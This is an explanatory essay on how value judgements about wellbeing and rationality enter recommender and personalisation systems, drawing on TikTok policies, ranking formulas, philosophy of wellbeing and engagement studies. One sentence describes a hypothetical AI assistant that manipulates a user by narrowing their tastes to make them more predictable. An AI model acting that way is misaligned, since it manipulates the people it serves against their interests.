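# Value judgements about wellbeing and rationality in personalisation systems

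## Where value judgements enter a personalisation system

A personalisation system is software that adapts what it shows, suggests or says to an individual user. Examples include video feeds, music services, fitness apps and chat assistants. To adapt, the software needs a way to distinguish better outcomes for the user from worse ones, which its developers have to supply. They usually express this as a daily step target, a category in a content policy or a coefficient in a ranking formula, rather than as a view about how to live. Each of these can contain a normative assumption, which is a claim about what is good, healthy or rational that the system relies on, whether or not anyone has stated it.

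TikTok's handling of sad videos is an example. Grover and Wang, two product heads at the company, described how its software looks for repeated themes, such as sadness or extreme dieting, among the videos it could recommend to someone, and replaces some of them with videos about other topics when it finds several. The videos don't break any rules. In the same announcement, they also reported that experts regularly warn the company against shutting out this kind of expression, because doing so can deepen isolation and because teenagers in particular may benefit from seeing how others cope. When TikTok (2021) began testing the approach, it said that a category may be "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". The company did not say how much sadness is too much, or for whom.

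The worry behind the limit is serious. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), researchers ran French teen test accounts on TikTok that signalled an interest in sadness or mental health struggles. Depressive content dominated their feeds within an hour of scrolling, and within three to four hours the accounts were receiving videos that romanticised suicide. TikTok had by then been working on the problem for almost four years, so the result also suggests that its limits were weak. A struggling fourteen-year-old may well be better off if the software replaces some of these videos with others. But if a woman whose father died last month wants to hear from other people in mourning, the same substitution removes the videos she is looking for.

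### From a million items to a screenful

TikTok's feed is a recommender system, a personalisation system that selects and orders items. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual design in four stages, based on company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents.

Moderation comes first. Automated filters remove items that break the platform's policies, or flag them for less favourable treatment later. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes software that reviews each post before it appears, removes clear violations and passes doubtful cases to human moderators. The company has started to use large language models for some of this work. It also keeps some material on the platform but makes it ineligible for the main feed, in categories that range from gambling to disordered eating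 and body image.

Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Some services draw the candidates from accounts the user follows. Others run a smaller, less compute-intensive version of the ranking model on all the remaining items.

In the ranking stage, the software scores each candidate for this user in this context and sorts the candidates by score. It then re-ranks the items as a set, since the top ten might otherwise all be about one news story. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, has penalised successive posts from the same author.

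A judgement has different effects depending on the stage at which a company acts on it. Replacing the fourth sad video in a row is re-ranking, and the user still sees some sad videos. In 2024, however, TikTok revised its guidelines to disqualify videos about sadness from the feed altogether, according to Tubefilter's *TikTok is cleaning up the For You Page* (2024). That is moderation, which usually applies to all users alike, so the teenager and the bereaved woman are treated the same. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) notes that by 2025 TikTok was again describing dispersal, this time of "mental health narratives", in the risk assessment that EU law requires of it. The new phrase also covers a different set of videos, since a video about a funeral can be very sad and have nothing to do with mental health.

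### The value model

Most of the personalisation happens in ranking, and the formula that produces the scores is the value model. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces the simplified version that Thorburn and colleagues devised. With P standing for "the probability of", it runs:

score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

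Dwell time is the time a user spends on an item. The terms with a plus sign predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as likes, comments, shares and time spent. The terms with a minus sign estimate whether the item belongs to a category the platform wants to limit.

The probabilities are predictions. Engineers produce them by training models on past behaviour, and can check them against what users go on to do. The weights (1, 3, 10 and so on) express how much each response matters. Data about sharing cannot establish that a share is worth ten likes until someone has said what purpose shares and likes should serve.

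An invented example shows how much can depend on one weight. Suppose a feed has two candidates for the next slot, a comedy clip and a filmed essay on grief. It uses the four engagement weights above, with dwell time in minutes. The sadness penalty in the last column is 3 times the probability that an item is "sad". A classifier estimates that probability as 0 for the clip and 0.9 for the essay.

| Item | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Dwell time | Score | Score with sadness penalty |
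|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Essay on grief | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

On engagement alone, the essay scores 4.0 and the clip 2.65, so the essay ranks first. With a weight of 3, the penalty takes 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 points off the essay, which drops it to 1.3 and puts the clip first. The two items tie when the penalty equals the original gap of 1.35, at a weight of 1.35 ÷ 0.9 = 1.5. This user sees the essay first if the weight is below 1.5 and the clip first if it is above.

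The data don't determine whether the weight should be above or below 1.5. An experiment could show that the penalty shortens sessions or raises satisfaction survey scores. Either finding would be useful, but someone would still have to decide which result counts as success. The weight also sets a trade-off that few people would defend openly. At a weight of 3, an item that is certain to be sad loses as much from its score as a certain comment would add, and half as much as it would lose if it were certain to come from a fake account.

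Other choices in the example matter just as much and look even more technical. If the classifier had scored the essay's sadness at 0.4, a weight of 3 would have left the essay in front, at 2.8. If an engineer recorded dwell time in seconds and kept the weight of 4, the essay would score 192.8 against the clip's 120.65, so the sadness penalty would make no practical difference.

### Six points of entry

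Value judgements enter a recommender through its objective, proxies, labels, weights, thresholds and defaults, and through the experts its makers consult.

The objective is whatever the company wants the system to achieve. Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube favours watch time and TikTok favours retention and time in the app, while Google and LinkedIn have let an algorithm find the weights that most improve one overriding metric. Automating the weights still leaves a value judgement, because somebody has to choose the metric. Aiming only to prevent harm doesn't avoid the judgement either, because a system that ranks items needs a standard for which are better as well as a list of harms. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a rule against false news doesn't determine which true news to show.

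Since nobody can observe enjoyment or understanding directly, engineers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the aim. In the invented example, dwell time contributes 3.2 of the essay's 4.0 points. Stray and colleagues observe in the 2024 version of their paper that if older people read more slowly, a metric built on dwell time will overstate how satisfied they are. Behavioural proxies also rely on the idea of revealed preference, that what people choose shows what they want.

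Labels group varied items into a category that software can act on. According to Tubefilter, TikTok's guidelines gave "statements of hopelessness, or sharing sad quotes" as examples of sadness, so a suicidal message and a line of elegiac verse could both qualify. Classifiers commonly learn such categories from examples labelled by paid raters. Stray and colleagues warn that these labels can be inconsistent, and biased by how a company selects its raters. A firm also decides which feelings need managing when it chooses what to detect, for example by building a detector for sadness but none for envy.

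A threshold sets the point at which a difference of degree becomes a difference in treatment. Grover and Wang say that TikTok's software acts on "multiple" sad videos, but they don't give a number. Chapman and Steinberg found a more specific example in an expert report filed for the plaintiffs in US litigation over harm to minors. According to the report, TikTok had an internal category called "objective harmful usage" for six or more hours of use a day, with a note that this was the 99th percentile. The percentile describes how long people spend on the app, but deciding that harm starts there is a judgement. It is a convenient one for the company, since only one user in a hundred falls into the category.

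Defaults determine what happens to people who change nothing. TikTok users who want to avoid a hashtag must find the filter and switch it on, whereas the limit on sad videos applies automatically, and the announcement mentions no way to turn it off. This arrangement rests on the assumption that people who would want more of these videos are fewer, or matter less, than people who need protection from them. That assumption may be right, but the company could investigate it by asking users.

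Finally, a company's choice of advisers can affect which viewers its policy puts first. TikTok names the International Association for Suicide Prevention among the experts it consulted, a sensible choice for a policy on self-harm. An organisation with that purpose will naturally think first of viewers at risk. A bereavement counsellor might have thought first of viewers in mourning and recommended a different limit, while accepting the same findings about suicide.

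Value judgements enter health apps and chat assistants at the same points, although these systems have no pipeline of this shape. A fitness app compares a day's steps with a target. Developers train a chat assistant to increase a number given by a reward function, and the ratings that number is based on reflect somebody's view of a good answer.

### Good for whom, and rational in what sense

Whether the sadness penalty helps the woman in mourning depends partly on facts about her and partly on what wellbeing is. Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts this with wealth, which is valuable only as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a standard division of theories of wellbeing into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Derek Parfit drew that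 division in 1984, and it remains the usual starting point even in work that criticises it, such as *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which argues for a more expansive classification.

Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one, with the most pleasure and the least suffering. Because they consider the whole life, they could favour an hour of painful viewing over the comedy clip if it eased the following months. Desire theorists hold that what is best for a person is whatever best fulfils that person's desires over a lifetime, so if the woman wants to hear about grief, the penalty counts against her wellbeing even if the comedy would have cheered her up. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge, friendship or achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. They could say that understanding a loss is worth a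 bad evening.

Each theory has a weakness that matters to a designer. Hedonism doesn't easily account for people who knowingly accept suffering for something they value more. Desire theories need a justification for counting ill-informed or compulsive desires, and objective list theories depend on who writes the list. A feed that maximises clicks resembles a crude desire theory, and one that penalises sadness resembles a crude hedonism. A single value model can easily combine both, with weights that nobody chose with either theory in mind.

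"Rational" is ambiguous too. Economists and decision theorists often use it to mean only that a person's choices are consistent. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. This doesn't restrict what people choose, so a man who picks one more video over sleep every night, and regrets it every morning, may be perfectly consistent. On a more demanding view, a choice is rational when the person endorses it on reflection. Brown draws here on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch the next video, from second-order desires about which desires to have. Brown's example is a lawyer who entered the profession to please her parents. She wants to practise law enough to do it every day, but on reflection she doesn't endorse that desire and would rather paint.

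The consistency and reflective standards can give different answers in a case that Stray and colleagues raise. Suppose a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, the user asks for dieting videos, and research links such videos to bad outcomes for people with eating disorders. If the request is steady and clear, the consistency standard gives the platform no ground for refusing. The reflective standard may give one, but only if the platform knows what the user would endorse on reflection, and a company can easily attribute to users whatever wishes suit its policy. Refusing for the user's own good is paternalism, and Stray and colleagues leave open whether it would be reasonable here, or even obligatory.

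### Mixed claims

A product team that tries to settle such matters by researching what harms wellbeing, then penalising it, will still rely on value judgements within the research. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova explains why in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* She calls an empirical hypothesis "mixed" when the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement, which may be moral, prudential (about what is good for a person), political or aesthetic. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Evidence can support or undermine this hypothesis, but only after researchers have decided what to count as wellbeing. "Repeated sad videos harm wellbeing" is mixed for the same reason.

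How a study defines wellbeing limits what it can find. Alexandrova notes that psychologists who measure it with life satisfaction questionnaires cannot discover that a constant complainer is doing well, and those who measure only pleasant and unpleasant feelings cannot discover that a tortured artist is flourishing. Similarly, a platform that measures wellbeing by mood after each session cannot discover that an essay on grief did a user good.

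One remedy is to state findings conditionally, as in "*if* wellbeing is a favourable balance of feelings, then repeated sad videos reduce it". Alexandrova traces this approach to the philosopher Ernest Nagel and rejects it. She argues that somebody still has to choose which definitions to study, and that leaving the values to outside specialists wastes what scientists learn about them from the facts. For example, psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's wellbeing because they had seen how institutions harmed orphans. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that the conditional form loses nothing. Researchers could adopt the definition that most of the community endorses, or report how many people accept the definition they use, and whoever settles the values would do it badly if they ignored what scientists know.

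Peters has a good case for published research, since a reader who rejects the definition can set the finding aside. But once a company sets the sadness weight at 3 in a working feed, the software ranks every user's feed as though the definition were correct, whether or not the user accepts it.

The two remaining dangers concern Alexandrova most. *Imposition* is bringing in a view of wellbeing that the people under study have good reason to reject. *Inattention* is failing to notice that one has taken a view. For example, she reports a UK Treasury economist insisting that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means". Her three rules for avoiding these dangers are to uncover the value presuppositions in methods and measures, check whether the results survive disagreement about them, and consult the relevant parties.

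### An attempt to name the values

The synthesis by Stray and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to do something similar for recommenders. The contributors came from universities, civil society groups and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. They asked which human values are most relevant to recommender systems, how a company might build a chosen value into a working product, and which ranking and interface designs would support it.

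They merged four existing compilations of values and took the result to a workshop of about 40 people. Of the 29 who gave their affiliation in a survey beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all the participants were based in the United States. The authors had expected this and added material from the feminist ethic of care and from African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people. This broadened the range of sources, but not of participants. The final list has 32 values under six themes, including mental health, entertainment, self-expression and control, and they do not present it as universal.

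They acknowledge that most metrics are proxies for what people care about, and they class long-term wellbeing as a major open problem, starting with how to define it. Their account of company practice begins after someone has decided to prioritise a value, and they offer no procedure for making that decision when values or stakeholders conflict. A team that wanted to limit sad videos could learn from them how to build a metric, test the change and watch for side effects, but it would have to decide for itself whether the weight should be 3 or 1.

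## Treating what people do as evidence of what is good for them

The value model described above gives an item points for its likely engagement. This ranking serves users well only if what people do is good evidence of what is good for them. Platforms rely on behaviour partly because they have so much data on it. They also collect survey answers and presses of a "show less" button, but Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that these are much rarer than clicks, and so harder to predict. The usual justification for using behaviour is revealed preference.

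### From a click to a benefit

Personalisation software counts a click as a choice, treats the choice as a sign of a preference, and treats satisfying the preference as a benefit to the user.

A click is a choice only if the user saw some alternatives and knew enough to pick between them. Often the user saw very few. *The Power of Rankings* uses a field experiment that varied the order of search results on the travel site Expedia, and finds that the order affects what people look into. A click on the top result therefore partly reflects its position. People also click to find out what something is. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) allow for this in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, a study of the furniture retailer Wayfair. In their model, shoppers can see a chair's price, photograph and rating in the search results, but have to click to read the reviews. A shopper who clicks, reads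 that the legs come loose and leaves has rejected the chair, but a system that counts clicks will score the visit in the chair's favour. It may also be unclear who clicked, because a whole family may share one Netflix account, as Milano, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*.

To infer a preference from a choice, a designer has to assume that people act on what they want and that the options include something they want. The first assumption fails when people act out of habit. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit. Software that models people as rational, apart from some random error, may infer that this person truly prefers to smoke. Fear can also make choices a poor guide to preferences. A man who has found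 a lump may watch one cancer video after another because he is frightened, while a gay teenager whose parents check his phone may scroll past the videos he most wants to see. The second assumption fails when someone has only two dull videos to choose from, because picking one shows only that they found the other duller.

The last step, from a satisfied preference to a benefit, relies on a crude desire theory of wellbeing that counts even ill-informed desires. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) describe a person who follows an influencer's advice to a highly rated restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and comes away wishing they had gone to a café nearby. They chose the restaurant and wanted to go there, but they were wrong about what the evening would be like.

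More data doesn't necessarily correct these mistakes. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of clicks, but Lyngs and colleagues stress that people systematically depart from ideal choice. Each additional cancer video the frightened man watches strengthens the software's prediction that he likes them. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) notes that behaviour can reveal preferences that nobody knew about, but is an incomplete and sometimes misleading measure of what users value.

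### The missing theory

Engineers could accept an imperfect measure if they had a good account of what it was supposed to measure. In *Like It or Not*, the philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that recommender research has no such account. The field usually describes a recommender as estimating users' preferences and then using the estimates to find good items for them. Khosrowi and Beck read this description as also a moral justification, because it defends recommenders by their effects on people's welfare and measures welfare by how far people get what they prefer. The justification needs a theory of which preferences matter to welfare and how choices reveal them. Most of the research, they say, has no explicit theory of this kind, only vague references to old economic ideas that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

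Their conclusion is compatible with recommenders doing people a great deal of good, but they deny that researchers have established this by showing that a system predicts clicks accurately. They want computer scientists to work with other disciplines on a proper theory of welfare for these systems.

Milano and colleagues had already described the economics behind the field, more sympathetically. They observe that the traditional task of "finding good items" is conceptually close to revealed preference and neglects where preferences come from, how easily they change and how much they depend on context. They also examine a newer approach, multistakeholder recommendation, which considers the interests of users, providers (such as musicians or hotels), the platform and society. Their main finding is that researchers design and theorise these systems along the lines of neoclassical welfare economics.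 Roughly, this means giving each party a utility, a number for how well an outcome satisfies its preferences, and looking for the outcome that does best overall. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde, of the advertising company Criteo, offer an unusually pure example in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*. They model shoppers as rational decision makers with limited information, and combine the conflicting aims of shoppers and retailer into a single welfare metric.

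Milano and colleagues think the approach has advantages. Online shops, for instance, often rank less popular products higher so that they don't sit unsold. This is a bias if the ranking is judged only by what the user wants, but a multistakeholder system can openly include selling these products as an interest of the shop and weigh it against the user's interests. Enthusiasm for the economic approach has since spread, and Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* for using it across machine learning in social settings.

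But welfare economics mainly helps with combining utilities once someone has measured them. If a click is poor evidence of how a listener's life is going, adding the musician's interests to the formula doesn't make it better evidence. Combining utilities also involves value judgements. Stray and colleagues point out that someone must decide what people vote on even in a voting system, and conclude that designers who use such methods are not excused from "making consequential normative choices".

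### Preferences that the system helps to create

Khosrowi and Beck also raise the possibility that users' preferences are not just hard to observe but created by the recommendations that are supposed to detect them. This is an example of performativity, the term Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025) use in *Performative Prediction* for the general tendency of predictions about people to influence what they predict.

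Suppose a service predicts that a new user will enjoy true-crime podcasts and puts several at the top of the screen. The user had no particular view about true crime, but listens because the podcasts are there, gets used to them and after a month goes looking for more. The prediction was accurate, partly because the service acted on it. An engineer who checks the records will see that the prediction was correct, but not that the user developed the taste only after it was made.

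Hildebrandt argues in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* that because the people who pay for recommenders want sales or advertising revenue, the software will tend to favour lucrative preferences and so help to produce them. This can happen without anyone intending it. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), systems trained to do well over a long period have an incentive to change what users want, and even systems that consider only the next response can cause undesirable shifts. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes a hypothetical AI assistant that improves its results by making someone more predictable, narrowing their tastes until they always order a burger and fries.

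People also acquire tastes from friends, teachers and radio stations, and are often glad of it. A person who came to love jazz through a music app has not obviously been wronged. But behaviour alone can't distinguish this listener from the burger eater, since both now choose what the software offers and keep coming back. To tell them apart, one would need to know whether they were aware of the influence, what they gave up, or whether they approve of the change, and a record of clicks shows none of this.

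The name "recommender system" may have made the problem easier to miss. In *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (4TU.Ethics, 2026), Alexandru Mateescu traces the name to a 1997 article by Paul Resnick and Hal Varian. Mateescu argues that it suggests helpful advice, whereas a name such as "preference shapers" would have drawn attention to influence.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

If engagement were a good guide to preference, people should at least say they want what an engagement-based feed shows them. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 US adults who used the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts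 that person followed. Participants read the two sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The table shows the effect of engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed. Effects are measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary, and by convention an effect of 0.2 is small.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
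|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. By the standard of revealed preference, users prefer engagement ranking. But they said they liked its choices only very slightly more, and liked its political tweets less. These differences are modest, so Twitter's ranking seems to have satisfied people's stated wishes about as well as sorting by time.

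Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's pool of about twenty tweets by how much the person had said they wanted them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Asking people what they want therefore has its own bias, at least in politics, although the researchers note that a larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from opponents.

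The study has other limits. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them. The study measured what people wanted to see, so it tests whether their choices reflect their preferences, but not whether they would have been better off seeing what they wanted.

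*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the mismatch. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed fitted their values fairly well (average correlation 0.30), but the ones the algorithm promoted from among these tended to go against their values (−0.15). In a replication, this mismatch held for Democrats, but there was a slight match for Republicans.

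How well engagement reflects users' values seems to depend on the kind of engagement. Users' likes and reposts matched their stated values, but their replies matched much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. People often reply to a post because they object to it. Yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which makes sense only if a reply is a very strong sign of wanting more. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop where users argue with a post and the algorithm then shows them more posts to argue with. They haven't tested this causally, and their records of individual likes, reposts and replies come from only 149 people.

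### Losing out by counting clicks

Twitter's users might have done better if they had argued less, but a platform can also fail people who never act against their own interests. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model in which a platform offers a user two items on each visit. The user, who is not swayed by habit, fear or temptation, picks whichever item is worth more to them at that moment, or neither.

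Items are either popular or niche. In the version that produces the figures below, a popular item has an average value of 1 to everyone. A small fraction *p* of users value niche items at (1 − *p*)/*p*, while everyone else values them at −1. If *p* is 1%, for example, that small group values a niche item at 99.

When the platform shows two popular items, a user picks one of them about 84% of the time. If it replaces one with a niche item, a user who dislikes niche items picks something only about 76% of the time. The rare fans of niche items now pick something on almost every visit, but there are too few of them to make up for the lost clicks. Besbes and colleagues prove that when *p* is small enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never show anyone a niche item, so it never discovers who the fans are. The fans keep clicking on popular items because nothing better is available,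 and the platform mistakes them for satisfied customers.

Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing each user one item of each kind. It stops showing the niche item once the user's choices lower the estimated probability that they are a fan below its starting value. For a platform that cares only about the present visit, this policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises average utility by 29.3%. For a platform that values future visits almost as much as the present one, engagement falls by 0.011%, because the trial period is short, and utility rises by 53.7%.

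That last figure follows from the model's assumptions. Fans make up a fraction *p* of users, and each gains roughly 1/*p* per visit, so the average gain is about 1 however rare they are. With popular items only, average utility per visit is ln(1 + 2*e*), or about 1.86, and 1 ÷ 1.86 is about 0.54. The gain is large because the model assumes that fans are more passionate the fewer of them there are, and because it adds up utility across people, so an enormous benefit to one user can outweigh small losses to many. Someone could reasonably reject either assumption. The direction of the result seems more robust than its size. In simulations with a different spread of tastes, which the platform did not know in advance, Besbes and colleagues again found that when few people valued niche items, a far-sighted platform could raise utility substantially while barely reducing engagement.

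In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt (2025) finds that error in measuring preferences makes a platform's recommendations more concentrated and welfare more unequal between majority and minority groups, even if the error is the same for both.

### How far the defence reaches

There is still a serious moral case for relying on behaviour. In a comic dialogue that Lyngs and colleagues wrote between fictional technology executives, a libertarian character argues that if people spend every spare second watching cat videos, the company should give them more cat videos. He asks what entitles his colleagues to nudge anyone towards poetry. A company that stops relying on behaviour has to use some other standard, and may end up imposing its own view of the good life on millions of people who don't share it. Asking users doesn't easily solve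 this problem, since their answers can depend on how and when the company asks. Milli and colleagues note that economists have traditionally trusted choices more than stated preferences, partly because people don't always do what they say they will.

Field experiments also suggest that personalisation based on behaviour can benefit people. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) reports a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer showed some shoppers rankings tailored to them and others a standard list of bestsellers. Shoppers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more. The researchers used a model of how people search to estimate consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. The retailer's algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit, but they estimated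 that personalised rankings still raised consumer surplus substantially. In another field experiment, described in *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020), recommendations generated a surplus worth 3.8% of sales. Consumers received a third of it, through lower prices, and the retailer kept the rest.

Wayfair's experiment also measured what shoppers did after buying. It covered 9 million consumers over two years and again compared personalised rankings with bestseller lists. Korganbekova and Zuber report that shoppers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Shoppers can try a product before deciding whether to return it, so fewer returns are better evidence of a good match than more clicks would be. Personalisation also made products from small and niche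 sellers 15% more likely to appear near the top. This suggests that ranking by behaviour need not disadvantage people with minority tastes, though bestseller lists are an easy standard to beat.

These results are good evidence that personalised rankings help people find things they are willing to pay for. They are weaker evidence that people benefit, because estimates of consumer surplus measure what a product is worth to people by what they are willing to pay for it. A shopper's purchase of cigarettes therefore counts as a gain. For furniture this hardly matters, since people usually know why they want a chair, can compare prices and can send it back. Users of a video feed have none of these safeguards. They often haven't set out to watch anything in particular, they have no prices to compare, and they can't get back the time they spend.

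A platform also cannot assume that dissatisfied users will leave for a better service. In an experiment for *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) first established what participants preferred and then had them choose with the help of different algorithms. An algorithm that served only the participant's interests led to more valuable choices. Participants were willing to pay for better recommendations, but they underestimated how much they would gain from them.

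The moral argument applies to fewer cases than its defenders often suppose. Respect for people's choices is a strong reason to show them a video they searched for, even if it does them no good, but a much weaker reason to act on a two-minute pause over a tweet, which may not have been a choice. An opponent of paternalism should therefore want platforms to give more weight to deliberate acts, such as following an account, and less to lingering and angry replies. This fits what Epstein and colleagues found about follows and replies, and some researchers go further and model the user as divided between impulse and considered preference. But a designer who weights behaviour in this way has decided which of a user's actions best represent what that user wants, and the record of those actions can't show whether the decision was right.

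## Separating impulses from considered preferences

One way to decide which of a user's actions should count is to model the user as two decision makers, one impulsive and one patient. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) apply this idea in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, comparing a feed to a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might well have welcomed a refill.

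The platform in their model aims only to benefit its users, not to earn advertising revenue. It can still make them worse off, because it observes how long they stay but not what they gain.

### A model of a divided user

In the model, a user looks at items one after another. An impulsive part, "system 1", reacts to each item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, a forward-looking part, "system 2", decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, taking into account what system 1 is likely to do later. Psychologists use the same two names for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, but Kleinberg and colleagues say their model doesn't rely on those connotations.

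Four quantities determine what happens:

- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while the interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). Each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*.

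In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. The last item of the first phase holds the user with probability *p*, the next one does so again with probability *p*, and so on. The expected number of extra items is therefore *p* + *p*² + …, or *p*/(1 − *p*). They are worth nothing to system 2, and each costs the user *W*. Adding the two phases gives:

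expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the net utility would be negative, system 2 never opens the app, and both figures are zero.

The table gives invented values for four versions of a feed, with *W* = 1 throughout.

| Version of the feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
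| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 11 | 1.0 |
| More moreish | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.905 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 1.1 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

In the original version, the first phase lasts 10 items on average and brings a gain of 10 × 0.2 = 2. The second phase lasts one item and brings a loss of 1. Raising *p* to 0.6 lengthens the second phase to 1.5 items, so sessions get longer while the user's net gain halves. If *p* reaches 2/3, the second phase lasts two items and cancels the gain. Above that, the user is better off quitting.

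If a platform kept raising *p*, sessions would lengthen to 12 items and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this pattern with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users. They prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

The last three versions all have sessions of about 11.5 items, so session length can't distinguish them. In the last one, moreishness rises but the user still gains because the items are also more valuable. Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse. If a platform replaces one short instructional video with a long series, people may stay longer because it takes them longer to learn what they came for.

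Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look for other evidence. A company could ask users how they feel after a session, check whether some people stop visiting while others stay longer, or insert a break and see who leaves. Survey results can be misleading, though. Their formula for sessions of a given length implies that, in both of the first two versions above, once a session passes about six items, the longer it lasts, the better it is for the user, since most long sessions happen because system 2 stayed interested. A company that found its users happiest after long sessions could therefore wrongly conclude that it should make the feed more moreish. To avoid this mistake, it would have to compare satisfaction between versions of the feed as well as between sessions.

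The model is theoretical and uses no data from a real feed. It assumes that users don't form habits and that items don't adapt to them during a session. Behaviour is similar in a variant where system 2 loses interest gradually, so the results don't depend on it losing interest all at once.

### Whose preferences count

Kleinberg and colleagues' analysis depends on a choice about values. They acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat system 2's as the person's "actual" preferences and system 1's as an obstacle. They therefore give no weight to whatever system 1 enjoys in the second phase.

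Suppose the model also counts the enjoyment a user gets from each item in the second phase. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 then affects sessions in the same way whatever that enjoyment is worth, but the effect on the user differs. If the enjoyment is worth 0.5 per item, net utility still falls, from 1.5 to 1.25. If it is worth 1, net utility stays the same, and if it is worth 1.2, net utility rises from 2.2 to 2.3.

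For people who resent the time they lose to a feed, giving impulses zero weight may be about right. But patient people can also judge badly. Someone who plans every evening around work may rest only when an impulse interrupts the plan, and a model that always favours the plan would count that rest as a loss.

### What behaviour cannot settle

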